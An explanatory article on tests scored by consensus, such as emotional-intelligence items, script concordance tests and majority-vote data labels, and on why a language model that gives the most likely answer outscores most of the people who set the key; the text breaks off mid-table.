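# Tests whose right answers are set by consensus, and how language models score on them

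## What does it mean to score a test by agreement?

Consensus scoring is a way of marking tests that have no independent list of right answers. The test maker collects answers from a reference group, either ordinary respondents or specialists, and gives test takers credit for agreeing with it. Psychologists score tests of emotional intelligence and social judgment this way, medical schools use a version of it to examine clinical reasoning, and machine-learning researchers do something very similar when they label data by majority vote. Researchers now also give such tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn largely by predicting text that people have written.

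*Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) describes a simple item of this kind. A test taker looks at a photograph of a face and picks the emotion it conveys from four labels. In the reference group, 5% of people chose "happy", 60% "sad", 20% "scared" and 15% "angry". The most common, or modal, answer is therefore "sad". But the person in the photograph may have felt scared, or may have been an actor who felt nothing in particular. A test maker needs a reason to mark "sad" as correct, and different reasons lead to different answer keys.

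### Where an answer key comes from

Most school exams use an independent key, which is based on a fact, a measured outcome or a proof rather than a vote. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 even if most of the class gets it wrong. Tests of judgment at work can also have an independent key if the test maker tracks people's job performance and gives credit for the responses associated with good performance. *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects* lists this empirical method of setting a key alongside expert judgment and theory.

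For the photographed face, the closest thing to an independent answer key is the report of the person portrayed, which psychologists call target scoring. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, describe a test in which a young woman talks about emotional events in her life and viewers rate how strongly she felt each of ten emotions. Viewers are scored on how far their ratings are from her own. When actors pose the expressions, the key is usually the emotion the actor meant to show. Barchard and Russell point out that target scoring has limits. Often nobody asked the person portrayed, and someone who was asked may have misread their own feelings. Target scoring also can't be used for questions about the meaning of emotion words, because those questions don't portray anyone.

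A theory key takes its answers from a stated scientific theory. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding uses a theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, in which emotions arise from how a person appraises an event. Each of seventeen emotions has its own pattern of appraisals. One item on the test, reproduced in *Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Hypersensitivity in Gifted Individuals*, describes a man who finishes a difficult task on time and under budget, and the keyed answer is pride. If a theory fits the evidence well but imperfectly, a key based on it will mark some correct answers wrong.

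The remaining option is a consensus key, which the test maker derives from what most ordinary respondents answered (a general consensus key) or what most specialists on a panel answered (an expert consensus key). The best-known ability test of emotional intelligence, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), has had both. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the test's revision, describes this history. The test's developers first defended a general consensus key, arguing that emotional expressions and emotional language had evolved. Critics objected that a crowd might fail to identify people who understand emotions unusually well, and the developers later recommended an expert consensus key.

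For the revised test they changed the procedure again. Eight psychologists received scoring manuals that summarised the research, judged every response option, and discussed the items they disagreed on. Items still in dispute were removed. Mayer and colleagues call this veridical scoring, from the Latin for truth-telling. It lies between an expert consensus key and an independent one, because the answers still come from a panel's agreement, but the panel members had to reconcile their views with published findings and with each other.

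Test makers mostly score by agreement because other ways of setting the right answers have failed. Barchard and Russell point to cases where experts believe that right answers exist but disagree about what they are, and cases where there are no genuine experts. Both situations arise in judging emotion from faces. Emotion researchers dispute what expressions mean, and no group is generally recognized as skilled face readers whose answers could serve as the standard.

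Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005) offer a more ambitious defence in *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*. They imagine testing the vocabulary of American colonists before Noah Webster had published his dictionaries. English professors at Oxford, the apparent experts, could well have rejected words such as "hickory" and "skunk", so a broad survey of English-speaking colonists would have given a better answer key. Legree and colleagues conclude that some knowledge exists only as opinion and has no other standard. The vocabulary example favours their argument because the way people use a word largely settles what it means, whereas a sitter's feelings do not depend on viewers' votes in the same way.

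### Turning agreement into a score

Once the reference group has answered, the test maker still has to decide how much credit each answer earns. Mode scoring gives one point for the modal answer and none for any other. Proportion scoring gives credit equal to the share of the reference group that gave the same answer. Medical educators use a third rule in the script concordance test, where an answer earns its number of votes divided by the number of votes for the modal answer. Applied to the photographed face, the rules give these marks:

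| Answer | Share of reference group | Mode scoring | Proportion scoring | Script concordance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Sad | 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Scared | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Angry | 15% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Under proportion scoring, an item's maximum score is the share of the group that chose the most common answer. This face is worth at most 0.60, while a face that 95% of the group called happy would be worth up to 0.95. Items that divide the group therefore count for less in the total. The script concordance rule removes that difference by rescaling every item to a maximum of 1. Mode scoring discards all information about the minority answers, and Barchard and Russell show that it can also put smaller groups within the population at a disadvantage. All of these rules give the highest mark to the most common answer, so someone who always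 gives typical answers can score very high.

Distance scoring requires ratings instead of labels. Suppose test takers rate the sadness of the same face from 1 to 5, and the reference group's mean rating is 3.8. An answer of 4 is 0.2 from the mean and scores well, while an answer of 1 is 2.8 away and scores badly. Legree and colleagues used this method for a test of driving knowledge, in which soldiers estimated how much a driver should slow down under various conditions. The soldiers' average answer for a driver with a head cold was 8.5 miles per hour, so a soldier who answered 10 was off by 1.5.

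Test makers can square the distances, which makes large misses count for more, or correlate a person's ratings with the group's means. They can also standardise each person's ratings first, since some people use only part of a scale. De Leng et al. call the version without any such correction raw consensus. In any version that measures distance from a mean, the best answer may be one that nobody gave. If half the group rates a face 1 and the other half rates it 5, a rating of 3 earns full marks.

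These choices leave a test maker a lot of freedom. In *Scoring situational judgment tests*, Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues (2006) built 11 keys for a single video-based test and found that their field had not agreed on the best way to score such tests.

### Tests that use these keys

Ability tests of emotional intelligence include items about social situations as well as faces. In one item from a test of emotion management, Connie loses touch with her colleague Wai-Hin, who has left for another job, and test takers choose the most effective thing Connie could do. The option that earns the most credit is to arrange to catch up with Wai-Hin and also make friends with her replacement. The test makers derived the credit for each option from experts' ratings.

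That item is similar in form to a situational judgment test, in which people read about a social or work situation and choose or rate possible responses. The National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) gives an example from the US military. A squad leader's tired soldiers want to sleep without putting up the tent, although it may rain. The leader can offer light duty the next day to the first four volunteers, make everyone sleep without tents, tell the squad to put the tent up together, or express sympathy but insist on the tent. The description doesn't establish which response is best, and the usual scoring methods include measuring agreement with experts or with the respondents as a whole.

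Agreement can also decide which questions get into a test. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* describes how 102 experts and 20 medical students reviewed the draft items of an admissions test. The developers kept an item only if at least 70% of the panel agreed on whether the response was appropriate. They kept 412 items and removed 176.

Script concordance tests, by contrast, use disagreement among doctors in their scoring. A candidate reads a case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, learns a new fact about the patient, and rates from −2 to +2 how the fact weakens or strengthens the case for that option. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which 30 of 42 specialists choose −2, 10 choose −1 and 2 choose 0. A candidate then earns 1 point for −2, a third of a point for −1 and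 about 0.07 for 0. In the actual study, average scores out of 100 rose with experience, from 51.6 for medical students to 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists.

The specialists in that study were also the panel, so each of them helped to set the key used to score them. A leave-one-out comparison corrects for this by scoring each person against a key built without that person's answers. Lambert and colleagues did this when they treated the specialists as panel members, but they used the common key to compare them with students and residents. The specialists' average in that comparison therefore includes a small amount of credit for agreeing with themselves.

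Ratings of social norms can be scored by their distance from the group's average. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Americans rated the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings for each. The researchers measured a person's accuracy by the average distance between that person's ratings and the group's means.

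In machine learning, answers set by agreement are often called "ground truth" or "gold labels". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) presents a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators judged how the second sentence relates to the first. Each validated pair needed three matching votes out of five to get a gold label, and 2% never got one. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes another dataset that uses the same threshold and leaves pairs without a gold label out of standard evaluations. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) explains that this practice assumes every item has one true label and that disagreement is noise.

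That assumption is easiest to doubt for subjective material. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) asked native speakers to judge whether YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic were sexist, with three annotators for each dialect. If two of the three say yes, the usual procedure is to label the comment sexist and mark a model wrong if it agrees with the third.

Machine learning researchers have also used consensus to label photographs of faces. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had ten people label each photograph in a large collection with one of eight emotions. They treated the majority label as an approximation to the truth and checked how often smaller groups arrived at it. Agreement was 46% with three people, about 67% with five, and above 80% with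 seven. Because the standard was a vote, these figures measure how quickly the vote settles as more people are added, not how often viewers read the faces correctly.

### Language models and the most likely answer

A language model is a neural network that, given a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. The average error over many examples is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

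Suppose the training text contained thousands of descriptions of the same face, each followed by one viewer's label, in the proportions that Barchard and Russell give. The best possible predictor would assign a probability of 60% to "sad", 20% to "scared", 15% to "angry" and 5% to "happy". Barsoum and colleagues trained one version of their image classifier to predict the full spread of labels in this way. It was a little over one percentage point more accurate at predicting the majority label than a version trained on majority labels alone.

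Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. They collect preference data, which record which of two or more outputs people preferred, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model gives each output a number. In the standard form, the difference between two outputs' numbers determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Developers then train the language model to favor outputs with high numbers. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, which serves as an independent answer key, but questions about tact or feelings rarely allow such a check.

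When someone asks the finished model a question, the software has to turn probabilities into an answer. It can sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most likely one. With the probabilities above, sampling produces "sad" about six times in ten, and taking the most likely answer produces it every time. A setting called temperature allows options between these two. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures make the most likely answers even more likely. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "sad" from 60% to about 85%. Strimling and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and averaged five replies to each question, which further reduced the random variation.

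A single human test taker is like one draw from the reference group, and may see the face in an unusual way. A model that has learned how the group tends to answer, and always gives the most likely answer, will say "sad" every time, and every rule in the table above gives that answer the highest score. It is therefore unclear whether tests with consensus keys favour systems trained to predict human text, and whether a high score reflects an understanding of emotions, patients and social situations or a good prediction of what people usually say about them.

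## Why does the typical answer outscore most of the people who set the key?

On a test with a consensus key, many people give the most common answer to any one question, but hardly anyone gives it to every question. A test taker who does can therefore outscore nearly everyone whose answers went into the key.

### Choosing between labels

Take the photographed face again, which 5% of the reference group labelled happy, 60% sad, 20% scared and 15% angry. To find the group's average mark under proportion scoring, multiply each answer's mark by the share of people who earn it and add up the results. Since the mark equals the share, this amounts to squaring the shares:

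0.05² + 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.425

Someone who gives the modal answer earns 0.60. On any item, the modal answer scores at least as high as the average person, because the group's average mark is a weighted average of the shares and so can't exceed the largest share. The two scores are equal only if everyone agrees or if all the chosen answers are equally popular. On an item with two options, where a share p of the group picks the more popular one, the modal answer leads by (2p − 1)(1 − p). That lead is largest, at 0.125, when three quarters of the group agree.

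The gap is wider under mode scoring. On the photographed face, the modal answer earns 1 point, but the average score is 0.60 because 60% of people chose that answer and the rest earn nothing.

On a single face, 60% of the group do as well as someone who gives the modal answer, but the advantage builds up over a whole test. If a test has 40 faces that all divide the group in these proportions, people average 24 points with mode scoring, and someone who always gives the modal answer gets 40.

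How exceptional a score of 40 is depends on how much people's totals vary. Assume first that everyone is equally able, so each person has a 60% chance of giving the modal answer to each item, independently of their other answers. The standard deviation of the totals, a measure of their spread, is then √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.1. A score of 40 is more than five standard deviations above the average, and any particular person's chance of getting it is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. With proportion scoring, people average 17 points with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the modal answers earn 24, which is again about five standard deviations above the average.

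*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which draws on more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, reports that the crowd's answer was better on average than the typical member's, though this varied greatly from question to question. The crowd was also more consistent than individuals, so its lead was considerably larger over a full set of questions.

People differ in ability, or at least in how closely they follow the group's way of reading faces, which is the only ability this key can measure. Suppose a person's chance of giving the modal answer still averages 60% but varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. These differences add up over 40 items, while luck tends to cancel out, so the variance of the totals (the square of the standard deviation) rises from 9.6 to 9.6 + 40 × 39 × 0.1² = 25.2. The standard deviation is then about 5.0, which puts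 the modal answers, still 16 points above the average, 3.2 standard deviations above it instead of 5.2. If people's chances vary by 15 points, the gap falls to 2.4 standard deviations. A very able person with a 90% chance on each item would average 36, and nobody can score more than the 40 that the modal answers get.

### Predicting the group and sampling from it

Knowing exactly how people answer doesn't produce this advantage by itself. Suppose a language model has learned the share of people who choose each answer for each face, and answers by sampling from those shares. Its expected mark per face is 0.425 under proportion scoring and 0.60 under mode scoring, the same as a randomly chosen person's. Over the 40 faces, its total under mode scoring averages 24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1.

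If the software always takes the most likely answer instead, the same model scores 40 with the same probabilities. A temperature of 0.5, which raises the chance of "sad" to about 85%, gives an expected score of about 34. The advantage therefore comes from giving the most likely answer.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result for a model trained on the answers of several experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. A model that reproduces this mixture exactly earns the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature can allow it to, because this acts like a majority vote among the experts.

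Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, which has an independent key because games are won or lost. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games, leaving out players above a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. They surpassed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes individual blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to the smaller variety of moves in those games.

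Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a much larger effect in an artificial setting. They invented many facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of them and were wrong about the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on text generated from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When its answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to an individual expert's.

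A correct answer that only 20% of experts give can still be the most common one if the experts' wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. If the experts share a mistake, the model's most likely answer will be wrong too. The model loses no points for this on a test with a consensus key, because the key contains the same mistake.

One exception to the rule that sampling earns only the average score depends on who wrote the training text. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform all its sources if experts write more about the subjects they know, because better answers then make up more of the text. Similarly, a model that samples from its training text could beat the average test taker if people who agree with the key wrote more of that text.

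The other exception is that a finished chatbot's probabilities can be much more lopsided than people's answers. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 35 models whether they agreed with 4,407 everyday statements and compared the results with answers from 2,046 people. People were often split nearly evenly, while most models gave "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting suggest that the later stages of training, including training on human preferences, push a model towards a single answer. Sampling from such a model gives nearly the same answers as always taking the most likely one, so it keeps the advantage as long as the most likely answer is also the group's.

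### Rating on a scale

Distance scoring needs a different calculation. Suppose n people rate how sad a face looks, and the key is the mean of their ratings. Let s² be the variance of individual ratings in the population they come from, which is the average squared distance between a person's rating and the population mean. This variance reflects differences in how people see the face and use the scale. A model that always gives its best guess at the typical rating has none of this variance, but its rating may differ from the population mean by a bias b.

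The key has an error of its own, because n people are only a sample. If their ratings are independent, the mean of the sample has a variance of s²/n around the population mean. The model's expected squared distance from the key is therefore

b² + s²/n.

A panel member's expected squared distance from the panel's mean is s²(1 − 1/n). It is slightly less than s² because each person's rating pulls the mean towards itself. The model does better than the average panel member when b² + s²/n is less than s² − s²/n, or

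b² < s²(1 − 2/n).

With 20 panel members, the model wins if its bias is below about 0.95 of the spread s. With five, the limit is about 0.77. With two, even an unbiased model can only tie. Strimling and colleagues had about 40 ratings for each social norm, for which the limit is 0.97. They measured plain distances instead of squared ones, so the exact limit is different, but bias and spread trade off in the same way. Over a whole test, b² in the condition becomes the average of the squared biases on the individual items.

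This makes the typical answer hard to beat. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a model can miss the key by one point on every item and still be closer to it than the average member of a panel of 20. A panel member can still score higher if their ratings are consistently near the group's mean.

A model that samples its ratings from the population's distribution loses this advantage too. Its expected squared distance is s² + s²/n, which is larger than a panel member's.

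### The effect of a person's own vote

The 2/n term in the condition comes entirely from counting each person's own vote in the key. If four panel members give a face an average rating of 4 and a fifth rates it 1, the mean of all five is 3.4, so the fifth person is 2.4 away from the key but 3 away from the others' mean. In a leave-one-out comparison, a person's expected squared distance from the mean of the other n − 1 people is s² + s²/(n − 1), and the model's distance from the same mean is b² + s²/(n − 1). The last terms cancel, so the model has the smaller expected squared distance whenever b² < s², meaning its bias is smaller than the spread of people's ratings, whatever the size of the panel.

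The same thing happens with labels. Suppose the reference group for the photographed face has 20 members, of whom one chose "happy", twelve "sad", four "scared" and three "angry". The person who chose "happy" scores 0.05 only because their own answer counts towards the key. If each member is scored against the other 19 instead, that person scores 0, each of the twelve who chose "sad" scores 11/19, and the group's average falls from 0.425 to 0.395.

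Nguyen and colleagues point out that people may have an advantage over models in their study, because only human votes decided the majority on each statement. To check how much this mattered, they recalculated the majorities with the model's own vote included. The models' rate of agreement with the majority rose by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, and their ranking hardly changed. About 23 people rated each statement, and a single vote would matter more on a smaller panel.

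### What research on averaging adds

Research on combining estimates separates error in a similar way. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging several people's estimates reduces the random error, so the average is near the truth if the bias is small. On a test with a consensus key, however, the group's mean replaces the truth. A bias shared by the whole group becomes part of the key, and a model that has learned the same bias loses no marks for it.

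*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* shows that when two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, their average is closer to it than the estimates are on average. If the true value is 50 and the estimates are 40 and 70, the errors are 10 and 20, or 15 on average, but the mean estimate of 55 is off by only 5. If the estimates were 60 and 70, averaging would bring no gain. When the key is the group's own mean, ratings always fall on both sides of it unless everyone agrees.

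The same paper describes experiments in which many people wrongly believed that the average of two estimates would be no more accurate than the typical judge. Someone who believes this would also be too surprised when typical answers score high.

Whether averaging helps depends on how the test maker scores errors. It is guaranteed to help under rules such as absolute or squared distance, which penalize an error at least twice as much when it is twice as large. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *the error of crowds*, one participant argues that a randomly chosen student's estimate would serve better than the group's average in that case. In an extreme example, half the group rates a face 1, half rates it 5, and a rating earns credit only if it exactly matches another person's. The average rating of 3 would then earn nothing.

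### How many people is a model worth?

Some tests correlate a person's ratings with the group's means instead of measuring distances. Here a simple model of the ratings is useful. Each person's rating is the sum of a shared part, the same for everyone, and a personal part unrelated to anyone else's. Let r be the mean correlation between two raters. If ratings are scaled to have a variance of 1, the shared part has variance r and the personal part has variance 1 − r. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the personal part by k. The correlation between their average and the shared part is then

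√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

The shared part is what the mean of a very large group would show. The table gives the correlation with it for two levels of agreement between raters:

| Number of raters averaged | r = 0.25 | r = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

When raters agree only weakly, a single rater does badly and the average of several does much better. Most of the gain comes from the first few raters. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports the same pattern in a forecasting contest and adds that averaging with friends may help less than with strangers, because friends' information may overlap.

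If the key comes from a small panel, every correlation with the key is lower. With ten panel members and r = 0.25, even someone who reproduced the shared part exactly would correlate 0.88 with it, and a single new rater would correlate about 0.44.

*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024) measured how many people's ratings must be averaged to match GPT-4's. The key was a set of published average ratings of English words for how related two uses of a word are, how concrete a word is, how positive or negative it is (valence), and how much its form resembles its meaning (iconicity). GPT-4 rated the words at temperature 0, following instructions close to those given to people. New groups of people also rated the words, and Trott averaged the ratings of random subsets of them until the average correlated more strongly with the key than GPT-4's ratings did.

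The formula can also be rearranged to predict this number, k. If c is the model's correlation with the key and r is the square of a single person's correlation, then k = c²(1 − r) / (r(1 − c²)). The next table compares these predictions, rounded up, with what Trott found.

| Rating task | Average person's correlation | GPT-4's correlation | Raters needed, by the formula | Raters needed, as measured |
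|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.37 | 0.60 | 4 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence | 0.55 | 0.75 | 3 | 11 |

The formula works for relatedness and concreteness but gives numbers that are too low for the other two tasks. It assumes that raters are interchangeable and their errors unrelated, but real raters vary in quality. Trott also notes that differences between the word lists, and in how many people rated each one, distorted the results for larger groups.

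The measured crowd sizes are small for a system trained on the writing of an enormous number of people. GPT-4's ratings have almost no personal spread, but their biases limit how large a crowd the model can match. Adding GPT-4's ratings to those of a small group of people gave better results than the group's ratings alone, which suggests that the model's errors partly differ from theirs.

### What removes the advantage

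A model loses its advantage if its typical answer differs from the group's. On the test with 40 faces and mode scoring, a model could miss the modal answer on 15 items and still score 25, one point above the human average, but missing 17 would put it below the average. This can happen even when a model always gives its own most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues used each model's more probable answer, and 25 of the 35 models still agreed with the human majority less than the median person did.

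A key from a different population can have the same effect, even if the model has learned its own population perfectly. Barchard and Russell give an example with two groups. In group A, 50% choose the first option, 25% the second, and 12.5% each of the other two. In group B, 40% choose the first option and 60% the second. Under proportion scoring with group A's own key, its members average 0.34 and its modal answer scores 0.50. With group B's key, group A's members average 0.35 and their modal answer scores 0.40, so its lead shrinks from 0.16 to 0.05. Under mode scoring with group B's key, only the second option earns a point, so group A's members average 0.25 and a model that always gives group A's modal answer scores 0.

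Similarity between groups matters for averaging in general. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* presents a model in which people can use a crowd's opinions to predict what they will enjoy. Their gain depends partly on how similar the crowd's preferences are to their own.

A small or divided panel can also, by chance, produce a key that differs from the population's typical answer. Barchard and Russell note that a sample is less likely to identify the population's most common answer when the top two options have shares of 40% and 35% than when one has 40% and the other three have 20% each. Averages of numerical estimates can also be unstable. Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts' percentage errors include so many extreme values that their average may not stabilize as more experts join. Averages of ratings from 1 to 5 are less prone to this problem because no two ratings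 can differ by more than four points.

Finally, always giving the typical answer is only a small advantage when items are near-unanimous. If 95% of people give the modal answer to each of 40 items, and again nobody is more able than anybody else, people average 38 under mode scoring, and about one in eight gets all 40. Someone who always gives the modal answer scores only two points above average, and a model that gives a different answer on three items scores 37, which is below average.

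## When is the majority's answer the right one?

Someone who always gives the typical answer will score well on a test with a consensus key whether or not the typical answer is right. For the score to measure knowledge, the answer most people choose must usually be correct. Mathematicians, anthropologists and psychologists have worked out conditions under which it is.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

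The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the oldest result in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches certainty.

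If each member of a group of three has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The figure is about 75% with 11 members and about 98% with 101. When each member's chance is below one half, as it may be on a hard question with a tempting wrong answer, the majority is less likely to be right in a larger group. If each member has a 40% chance, the majority is right 35.2% of the time in a group of three and only about 2% of the time in a group of 101.

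The independence condition is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this is the normal situation in courtrooms and on many expert panels. People who judge a photographed face also all see the same evidence, so if the person in the photograph was hiding a feeling, asking more viewers will not reveal it.

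A later version of the theorem allows for this. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth (plus half the probability that they point neither way). Suppose viewers choose between two labels for each face. For 80% of the faces, the expression fits the feeling, and each viewer has a 70% chance of being right. The other 20% are misleading, and each viewer has a 30% chance. A single viewer is then right 62% of the time and a majority of three 67%, but no majority, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time.

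Adding people can make a group less accurate if the newcomers know less. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. Giving the expert's vote more weight would help, but that requires knowing who the expert is, which is difficult without an answer key.

### Recovering a lost answer key

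Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed that people's competence can be estimated from how much they agree with each other. They were writing for anthropologists, who ask people about the plants, diseases or customs of a culture without knowing the right answers. They started from the idea that tennis players should agree with each other about tennis more than non-players do.

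Their cultural consensus model assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people's answers resemble each other only because of that shared key, and that each person has a competence D that is the same for every question. A person knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses at random among the L options. Someone with a competence of 0.7 therefore gets 0.7 + 0.3/5, or 76%, of five-option questions right on average.

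Two people with competences D₁ and D₂ can give the same answer in four ways:

- Both know it, with probability D₁D₂.
- The first knows it and the second guesses it, with probability D₁(1 − D₂)/L.
- The second knows it and the first guesses it, with probability D₂(1 − D₁)/L.
- Neither knows it and they make the same guess, with probability (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L.

The sum is the probability M that their answers match:

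M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

In other words, they are certain to match if both know the answer, and otherwise they match one time in L. Rearranging the formula gives

D₁D₂ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1).

The right-hand side contains only the number of options and the rate of agreement, both of which a researcher can observe. One pair of people gives only the product of their competences, but three people form three pairs, and the three products are enough to work out each person's competence.

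Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara answer 200 questions with four options each. Ann and Ben give the same answer to 122 questions, Ann and Cara to 110, and Ben and Cara to 95. The formula converts these agreement rates of 0.61, 0.55 and 0.475 into products of the pairs' competences, which are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. Ann's competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.6 and Cara's 0.5. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, and the researcher looks for the competences that best fit all the equations.

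The competences then help reconstruct the answer key. Suppose Ann labels a face "sad" while Ben and Cara label it "scared". If "sad" is correct, the probability of these three answers is 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.125, or about 0.011. If "scared" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.625, or about 0.022. For each of the other two labels, it is below 0.001. If all four labels were equally likely to begin with, "scared" now has a probability of about 65% and "sad" about 31%.

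In this case the method gives the majority's answer, but it can also give a minority's. On true–false questions, the vote of a person with competence D is weighted by the natural logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D). One person with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.94 and outweighs four people with a competence of 0.3, who have 0.62 each. An ordinary consensus key counts every vote equally, so it would give the four people's answer.

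Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true–false questions of general knowledge. These questions had an independent key, so the researchers could check the results. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores, and the reconstructed key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. A key reconstructed from only four students, two strong and two weak, was right on 37, and its three errors were all on questions that had split the four students evenly.

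The only question that all 41 students got wrong was whether an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. He had not, but most of the students thought he had. The method counts a shared mistake like this as knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement were slightly too high, averaging 0.54 instead of 0.49, and Romney and colleagues partly attributed this to the Spartacus question.

A second study, in a Guatemalan town, shows how the method can reveal that a group has no common answer key. Twenty-four people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and the pattern of their agreement fitted a single key. Their average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the pattern did not fit a single key, and some people's answers went against the main tendency. Everyone agreed that diabetes was not contagious, but they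 split 12 to 11 on its remedy. A test maker could still have scored the hot–cold answers by consensus, since every question has a most common answer, but the scores would not have measured knowledge of a shared belief.

The check for a single key can't show that the key is true. In the Guatemalan study, 17 of the 24 people classified polio as not contagious, which is medically wrong. Their answers may well have accurately described what people in the town believed.

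Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already applied a similar idea to medical records, where observers may classify the same patient differently and nobody knows the true classification. Their procedure starts with a rough guess at the true classifications. It uses the guess to estimate how often each observer is wrong, then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Machine-learning researchers now use the same method to combine labels from many annotators, as an alternative to a plain majority vote.

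A language model that always gave the most common answer would look almost perfectly competent by this kind of analysis, because it would match each person about as often as the reconstructed key does, including on the question about Spartacus. A model trained on people's writing also violates the assumption that respondents answer independently, because it learned its answers, including its mistakes, from people like those it is compared with.

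### Can a crowd of novices replace the experts?

Legree and colleagues, who defended consensus keys with the example of colonial vocabulary, apply what they call consensus based measurement to practical knowledge that people pick up from experience, such as how to supervise others. Novices have each had only a few relevant experiences, which differ from person to person, so their ratings scatter widely. Experts' experiences overlap much more, so their ratings lie close together. If both groups' ratings centre on the same point, averaging cancels out the novices' errors, and the average rating of many novices can stand in for that of a few experts.

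Legree and colleagues at first expected only a moderate correlation between the two keys, somewhere between 0.40 and 0.60. They planned to pick out the more knowledgeable test takers step by step and build better keys from their answers. This proved unnecessary, because the correlations were much higher in all four of the data sets they report:

| Test | Experts | Test takers | Correlation between the two keys | Correlation between scores from the two keys |
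|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, first test | A small group | 193 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Supervision, senior enlisted soldiers | 88 | 1,891 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
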